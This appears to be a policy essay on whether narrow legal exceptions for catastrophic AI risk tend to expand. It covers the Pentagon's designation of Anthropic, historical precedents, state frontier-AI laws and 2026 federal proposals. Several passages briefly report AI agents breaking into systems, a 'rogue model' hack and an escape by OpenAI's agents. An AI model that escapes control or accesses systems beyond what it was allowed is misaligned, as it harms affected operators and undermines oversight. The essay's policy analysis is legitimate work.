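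MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Anthropic would train its restrictions into the model, so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

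Kapoor and Narayanan see the designation as an example of creeping government control, and the 2018 statute supports their fear. It was a narrow exception to normal purchasing rules, with a list of forbidden acts, yet officials applied it to a company that had openly stated its contract terms. But the statute was not an AI safety law, and as Ball points out, Hegseth would have had the same power even if Congress had rejected every proposal about catastrophic AI risk.

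Ball's remedy, a narrow law on catastrophic risk, would not have protected Anthropic either, because Hegseth could have ignored it and used the older statute. Defining a limited role for the state works only if the law also prevents officials from using other statutes to reach the same result.

### What happened to earlier exceptions

The clearest American example of an exception expanding is the authorization of military force that Congress passed three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The White House wanted authority to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States, but before passing it, Congress limited the text to those who had planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, and anyone who harboured them.

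The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force was aimed at those responsible for the September 11 attacks, but it let the president determine who they were, and it had no end date and no list of countries. Later administrations extended it to "associated forces", a phrase it does not contain. They used it against al-Shabaab in Somalia, which formed years after the attacks, and against Islamic State even after it had broken with al-Qaeda. Courts rarely examined these decisions.

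Nuclear power licensing in the United States became more demanding over time. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors with a licence, under a general standard of adequate protection for public health and safety. In 1971 a court required much fuller environmental reviews, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led to many new safety rules. Regulators also required companies to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, a standard with no fixed limit because what is achievable depends on technology and cost. Regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high interest rates, slow growth in electricity demand and badly managed projects also contributed to this gap.

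Nuclear licensing became stricter for the companies it already covered, but it did not spread to coal plants, even though coal smoke killed far more people. An AI exception could likewise apply to only a few developers, as its supporters promise, and still burden them far more than anyone had voted for.

By contrast, rules on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, narrowed over time. Scientists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments in 1974, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines banned the most dangerous experiments and required containment matched to risk for the rest. Tests and experience then suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

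It could do this quickly because Congress had considered many bills on the subject but passed none, so no statute prevented it. Scientists who wanted to do the experiments also had a strong influence on the process. Even here the exception expanded somewhat, because the committee that advised the NIH on the guidelines later began reviewing human gene therapy.

The controls on encryption exports took longer to undo. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. In the mid-1990s, companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. In 1997, a graduate student using a network of computers found a 40-bit key in about three and a half hours. Because the limit was public, anyone could see that it no longer made sense. Software companies and banks lobbied against the controls, an appeals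 panel ruled in 1999 that some of them violated free speech, and the Clinton administration relaxed most of them in 2000.

An exception can create opposition if it burdens a rich industry with many customers. Restrictions on volunteers who modify open-weight models are more likely to last than restrictions on leading AI companies, because the companies are better able to resist rules they dislike.

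In October 2014 the federal government paused funding for new gain-of-function research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially halted about 20 projects, but the NIH exempted roughly half after researchers complained that it had stopped useful work. Officials had tied the pause to a review of the risks, and they lifted it in December 2017 when they finished a new system for judging projects individually. The pause never became a general ban on virology, but President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025, after the COVID-19 pandemic and a bitter argument about its origin.

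Five famous cases can't establish how often exceptions grow, but they suggest what makes them grow or shrink. The authorization of force grew because presidents could decide whom it covered, with no end date and little review. Nuclear rules grew because the standard had no natural limit. The rules on DNA shrank after evidence of safety accumulated and an agency was free to act on it. AI may be a harder case than DNA because each new frontier model makes some of the evidence about the last one obsolete, while the basic DNA experiments stayed much the same as scientists learned about them.

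### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The first American bill aimed at extreme risks from frontier AI became narrower before it became law. California legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), critics objected to its new liability for developers and to a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely, which open-weight developers might be unable to meet. They also objected to requiring cloud companies to monitor customers' AI development, which raised fears of surveillance.

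Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September and called for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. An expert working group recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, mostly followed that approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what legislators had dropped.

Governor Hochul narrowed New York's RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The version that passed banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York governors can negotiate changes when they sign a bill, and Hochul used this power to bring the act close to California's law.

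| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
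| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model trained with $140 million of compute, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $14 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53.

Supporters of an exception can fairly say that the process made these bills narrower. But the objection is about what happens after a first law takes effect, and SB 1047 never became law. Its history shows that companies and other critics can win concessions while a governor can still veto a bill. The authorization of force also became narrower during drafting, but its scope still grew later.

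The laws are too new to be a good test of whether exceptions expand. Requirements have grown somewhat. Illinois enacted the annual audits that California had abandoned, and California added its rules for auditors a year after SB 53. But it is hard to attribute this growth to SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe a Michigan bill that proposed annual audits months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the demand already existed. Legislators also passed the additions by ordinary votes, and Illinois's law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. None of the additions extends the exception to ordinary chatbots or hiring software. A better test will come after a serious AI accident, when legislators are under pressure to act quickly.

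### Tools for keeping an exception narrow

Supporters of an exception also have a reason to limit it. Volokh points out that a useful first step can fail because swing voters fear it will lead to a second. If legislators can make the second step less likely, more people may support the first.

The Anthropic case shows how a closed list can fail to keep a power narrow, because the judges read an ordinary verb at the end of the list broadly. Drafters should define such verbs, leave out phrases like "or otherwise", and say whether a person must have intended harm. The authorization of force also had a short list of enemies, but it did little to limit the power because the president decided who was on it.

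A sunset clause puts an end date on a power, so its supporters have to defend it again after the original panic has passed. In 2001 Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act. The dates did little to limit the 14 provisions that Congress made permanent in 2006. But the provision that officials had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk kept coming up for renewal, and Congress restricted it in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020. Sunsets can also end good laws through neglect. If a useful law has an 80 percent chance of renewal each time, its chance of surviving three renewals is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

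**Limits on delegation.** The DNA guidelines became looser because the NIH could act alone, and the authorization of force became broader for a similar reason. Legislators can let an agency relax a rule by itself but require a vote before it regulates a new risk or imposes a stronger restraint. The vote could delay the response to a sudden new danger. A temporary emergency power would reduce that delay, provided that the power really ends.

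**Published criteria.** If a pass mark is public, critics can show when it has become absurd, as they did with 40-bit encryption. Ball is alarmed by a federal programme to test models before release against standards that officials plan to keep classified. He imagines the government testing models the public has never heard of against rules that can't be discussed.

**Court review.** Courts helped to undo the encryption controls and struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic, but the other stayed in force for the 200 days between Anthropic's filing on March 9 and its loss on September 25. The appeals court refused to suspend it in April, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.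 CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company has said the Pentagon's action cost it billions of dollars in business. A statute can set a deadline for the court and bar judges from deferring to the agency, though judges may still be reluctant to overrule officials who say that lives are at stake.

A law can limit an exception by requiring officials to make specific findings before they use it, as the 2018 statute already did. Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had to seek less intrusive measures first and could have just stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Hegseth had found an immediate designation to be the only reasonable option, and that the court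 accepted this. In the California case, Judge Lin examined the government's reasons much more closely and found them baseless. Officials can always write the required finding, so it protects a company only if a judge will examine the evidence behind it.

### A sample clause and its weak points

A clause that combined these tools might read:

> The Agency may suspend the release of a covered model for up to 60 days if it finds in writing that the model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon that could kill more than 1,000 people, and that no less restrictive measure would prevent this. The Agency must base its finding on tests whose pass marks it published before testing. It may not add other risks to this section, or suspend a model twice on the same evidence. If the developer seeks review, a court must decide within 21 days, without deference to the Agency, or the suspension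 ends. No official may use any other law to suspend a release because of this risk. This section expires after four years.

An agency that wanted more power could still get it under this wording. No safeguard stops every determined attacker, so officials could nearly always say that no milder measure "would prevent" the harm. Changing the words to "would substantially reduce the risk" would help, but people would then argue about what "substantially" means. The agency also sets the threshold for "expert-level help", and a low enough threshold would cover most capable models. "Release" might include a minor update or access for a new group of customers. If repeating a test counts as new evidence, the agency could impose six suspensions in a row and keep a model off the market for 360 days.

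The ban on using other laws is the part that answers the Anthropic case, but it is also the easiest to evade. An official could give a different reason for using another statute, or call the company's chief executive and ask for a delay. A company that hopes for government contracts might agree, and a court would then have no order to review.

Some of the limits reduce safety. If the court misses its deadline, the suspension ends, and the developer could publish weights that nobody can recall. A legislature worried about this could let the suspension continue until the court rules, but if the judges were slow, the agency would get the long delays that the deadline was supposed to prevent.

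No clause can stop a later legislature from amending it. Volokh suggests that constitutional rights can help limit expansion, because people accept small restrictions more easily when they know courts would block large ones. American courts have not settled how far free speech protects the publication of model weights, so AI developers can't yet count on that protection. He also suggests pairing a new restriction with something its opponents want, so that neither side gains momentum from the vote. A legislature could, for example, combine the clause with a guarantee that developers below the threshold need no permission to publish their models. The concession many companies want most is the displacement of state AI laws.

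## Applying the steps to United States federal policy in 2026

The Trump administration was committed to light-touch governance throughout 2026, but it began to make exceptions. In March it proposed a national AI policy with no new regulator. In June it set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models, and in September the leaders of six companies signed an accord with the president that promised outside audits. None of this was binding, but members of Congress proposed binding rules, most fully in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill.

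| | March framework | June executive order | September accord | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | "National security considerations", undefined | Advanced hacking ability | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack in unintended ways | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident with a listed cause |
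| **Coverage** | Nobody | Developers who volunteer a model | Companies that train and deploy frontier models; six signed | Developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, in three tiers |
| **Trigger** | None | The model passes a classified threshold | None; the controls are continuous | A release, an incident or a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Restraint** | None | Government access for up to 30 days | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Published plans, reports, audits and emergency suspensions |
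| **Limits** | No new rulemaking body | Voluntary; authorizes no licensing | Voluntary; no penalties | Suspensions expire and courts can review them; the Act has no end date |

### The March framework

In its legislative framework of March 20, the White House (2026) asked Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own fields, and industry would lead on standards. Most of the document concerns children, electricity prices, copyright, free speech and jobs. The only recommendation that mentions frontier models is that Congress ensure national security agencies have the technical skill to understand these models and plan for any dangers, partly by consulting developers. Winter and Bullock recommend this kind of preparation, which does not restrict anyone.

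The framework would also have kept states from making their own exceptions. It called for preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and decide how their own agencies use AI.

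Another recommendation would weaken light-touch governance itself. It would not let states "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If a terrorist used a model in an attack, a state might be unable to punish the developer even for ignoring obvious warnings. Removing remedies for harm increases the need for rules to prevent it. The effect might be small, because "penalize" could mean only fines, which would leave victims free to sue.

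### The June executive order

The administration began to consider an exception after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Officials were also negotiating an executive order on voluntary reviews. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured it, but that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March, led a last-minute push against it. Trump postponed the signing, and the version he signed on June 2 cut the review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

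Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies must develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get access so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

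The 30 days therefore go to the government. The time hospitals and banks get depends on the gap between the partners' access and the public release, and the order sets no minimum for that gap.

Much of the order concerns resilience. It creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan have asked for measures like these. But an executive order cannot provide new money, and this one only directs the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have money available.

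The named harm is narrow, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. This limits officials less than it seems to, because they could still restrict a model under another statute, as Ball says they did with export controls. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggests that officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. A developer that hopes for defence contracts may find a voluntary request hard to refuse, and the order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

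In August the administration showed companies the finished review framework at the White House but decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, and that a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. Some people think this will help open-weight developers because they will avoid a review, while others fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. Excluding open-weight models makes little sense for safety, since their release can't be reversed.

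Thierer called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Both have a point, because secrecy can hide both lax and unfair reviews. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, wants the reviews done by a civilian agency that people can question.

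During the review, a company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the submitted model, which would briefly restrict internal use as well as release. This is stricter than the order's text.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk of xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

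- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord is much broader than the June order. It adds biological and chemical threats and applies from training onwards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes the companies' promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Hugging Face breach fits that description, and a review before release would have missed it.

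Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). A company could hire a friendly auditor, limit the audit to easy questions and still keep its promise. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

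The accord still changed the administration's position. Eastland points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump had called fears of AI doom "a hoax" and Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the four steps in law. Companies that have publicly called these controls critical will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them would be ruinous.

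### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53 but closes two gaps in that law. It covers help with a "cyber weapon" even when a human directs the attack, which would include a criminal gang using a model to shut down hospitals. It would also require developers to report any theft of a model's weights or loss of control within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt.

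The duties depend on the size of the company. Figures for revenue and AI spending cover the previous three years and include affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; annual compliance audit; register |
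| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | A licensed verifier judges, at least every six months, whether the safeguards are adequate |

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, stresses that a large developer has to show that it follows its own plan, while a very large one also has to satisfy a verifier that its safeguards are good enough. A company enters these upper tiers only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, much as it would under SB 53. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test for large developers.

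The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. This protects small companies from an ambitious regulator, but only Congress could respond when dangerous models need less compute. The safety plan, incident reports and emergency orders apply only to frontier models, so the government could not use the bill to suspend a dangerous model below the frontier threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were already below it.

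The bill's standard for adequate safety is also weak. Verifiers would check for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and could enable only one catastrophe, Ball's $5 trillion attack. Its benefits outweigh the risk as long as the probability of the attack is below

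$100 billion ÷ $5 trillion = 2 percent.

The standard would therefore accept a 1 percent chance of the attack, which is an expected loss of $50 billion, even if a $1 billion safeguard could eliminate that risk. A better standard would require every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs.

Very large developers would choose their own verifiers, so they would have an incentive to pick lenient ones. But the department could revoke a verifier's licence or order an extra assessment at any time. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be their main reason to be strict.

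The strongest restraint is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company could ask the department for a hearing, but courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order until the secretary made it final. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

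The word "imminent" should limit this power to emergencies, but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of harm. A small chance of disaster five years from now is arguably a present risk, so a secretary could use the power against many ordinary frontier models. Congress could prevent this by requiring evidence that the harm itself might happen soon, for example within 90 days.

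In other respects the power has tighter limits than anything the administration created. The secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, publish final orders and lift an order once the danger had passed. A second provisional order could not rest on the same facts. The bill also makes this the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would address part of Ball's worry about national security agencies acting on their own terms. But it would not have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon, which gave a different reason for its action, and it leaves officials free to use other laws against models below 10^26 operations. The bill also has no sunset clause.

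### Other proposals in Congress

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the day the FRONTIER Act appeared. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Penalties could reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The duty makes sense for models on a company's own computers, because an order is useless if nobody can carry it out. It has the same difficulty with open-weight models as SB 1047 did. Congress would also have to choose between the two bills' emergency powers, since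 the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's power exclusive.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. At a hearing on September 30, he argued that a company must pay when its faulty product hurts people. His position conflicts with the March framework when a criminal causes the harm. It is easier to apply to an escape like OpenAI's, in which the developer's own agents did the damage and no criminal was to blame.

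Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an outline of six principles on October 7. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed her reliance on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards are usually voluntary, and her plans to strengthen the defences of state and local governments. Its main objection is that audits by both the government and private verifiers could become an "FDA for AI". Cantwell's introduction says that covered models should not be released before an independent audit, but her section on audits does not make that a condition. One sentence in a bill would resolve the ambiguity. Cato's fear is reasonable, because requiring a model to pass an audit before release is much more restrictive than requiring an audit that only reports problems.

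Her outline is also the clearest example of an exception mixed with general regulation. It covers "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", and includes fairness in important decisions about people, online safety for young people, and company funding for apprenticeships. Some of these may be good policies, but the case for imposing restraints before a pandemic occurs does not support them.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently and argued on the Senate floor in the first week of December that the country should consider AI development a national emergency. The other proposals would all let companies keep building more capable systems.

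### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports within 72 hours. A state could shorten that deadline to 24 hours if the Act set a floor, but not if it set a ceiling.

Congress has already rejected the broadest ceiling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That December the president ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws the department considered onerous. The effort had stalled by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

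Obernolte and Trahan then offered a bargain in their 269-page discussion draft of June 4. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, and in exchange it would have imposed binding federal duties and audits on the leading developers. Both parts would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Two industry groups supported the draft, but the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed it, as did Public Citizen and other advocacy groups. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that Lieu and his fellow chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion.

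Companies care about the ceiling because they usually train one model for the whole country. If one state requires incident reports within 24 hours and another requires an audit every three months, a national developer has to do both, so the strictest rule on each subject becomes the rule everywhere. Cato makes this argument against a floor, which it thinks would just add a federal layer to the state ones. Congresswoman Erin Houchin warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A ceiling also appeals to opponents of an exception because it stops fifty legislatures from expanding the exception.

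Supporters of strong rules worry about a federal ceiling because no state could correct a standard that turned out to be too weak, and Congress might take years to do so. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that states had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. His organisation would still accept preemption, according to its policy paper, if the federal rules were strong and displaced state law only on the subjects they covered.

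The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block a narrower range of state laws than the June draft, but would do so permanently. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

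However, the bill sets no delay for preemption, while it would give large developers a year after enactment to publish a safety plan and the Commerce Department 180 days to set up incident reporting. If preemption reaches existing state laws, as Trahan's office expects, California could lose the power to enforce SB 53's planning duties up to a year before the federal ones begin.

The bill also leaves unclear what states could do about smaller models. Its ceiling refers to developers of any AI model, but it defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models. A court might decide that states could regulate a dangerous model below 10^26 operations, or that nobody could.

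In November Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would displace only state laws that were less strict, so states could keep stricter ones. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Displacing only weaker state laws removes most of what companies and Republicans would have gained from the bargain, since a developer that already meets a strict federal rule gains little from it.

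A temporary ceiling would be a better compromise. It could start when the matching federal duties take effect, cover only developers with those duties, and expire unless Congress renews it. Companies would get one set of rules, and states would regain their power if Congress failed to keep the rules up to date.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Lau and colleagues also report an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. This gives them more leverage on preemption, because states are now more likely to pass strict laws if Congress does not act.

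Democrats still cannot legislate alone. They are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, but in early December lawmakers had still not agreed on preemption or on the core of a bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January must be reintroduced.

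There is some room for a deal. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The companies that signed the accord support audits, as do many safety advocates and, at least in principle, the president. Incident reporting is nearly as uncontroversial. The hard questions are who chooses the auditors, whether a failed audit can stop a release, and whether states can add to the federal rules.

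The administration's own exception expanded during the year. It covered no harms in March, hacking by June, and by September also biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems on their own. This does not show that each step caused the next. The Mythos announcement preceded the order, and a series of break-ins by AI agents and an election campaign preceded the accord. Eastland cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter rules. Under that pressure, Trump might have signed the accord even if he had never issued the order.

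The exception was also too weak. A developer could have refused the June review, ignored the September accord and released a dangerous model without breaking any rule that either created. Like other voluntary measures, the review and the accord mainly affect companies that already want to be careful.

Weak rules can still give officials a good deal of power, because a classified threshold and an unpublished framework leave them free to favour or pressure particular companies. The FRONTIER Act would give the government far more formal power, but it would also make officials put their reasons in writing and eventually defend them in court. For someone who fears an expanding state, the Act could improve on the informal arrangements if Congress tightened the definition of "imminent" and added an end date.

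The greater risk of expansion in the new Congress is that members will combine rules on catastrophic risk with rules on the many other things voters dislike about AI. Obernolte and Trahan avoided this in July by taking the safety rules out of their 269-page draft and introducing them as a separate bill.
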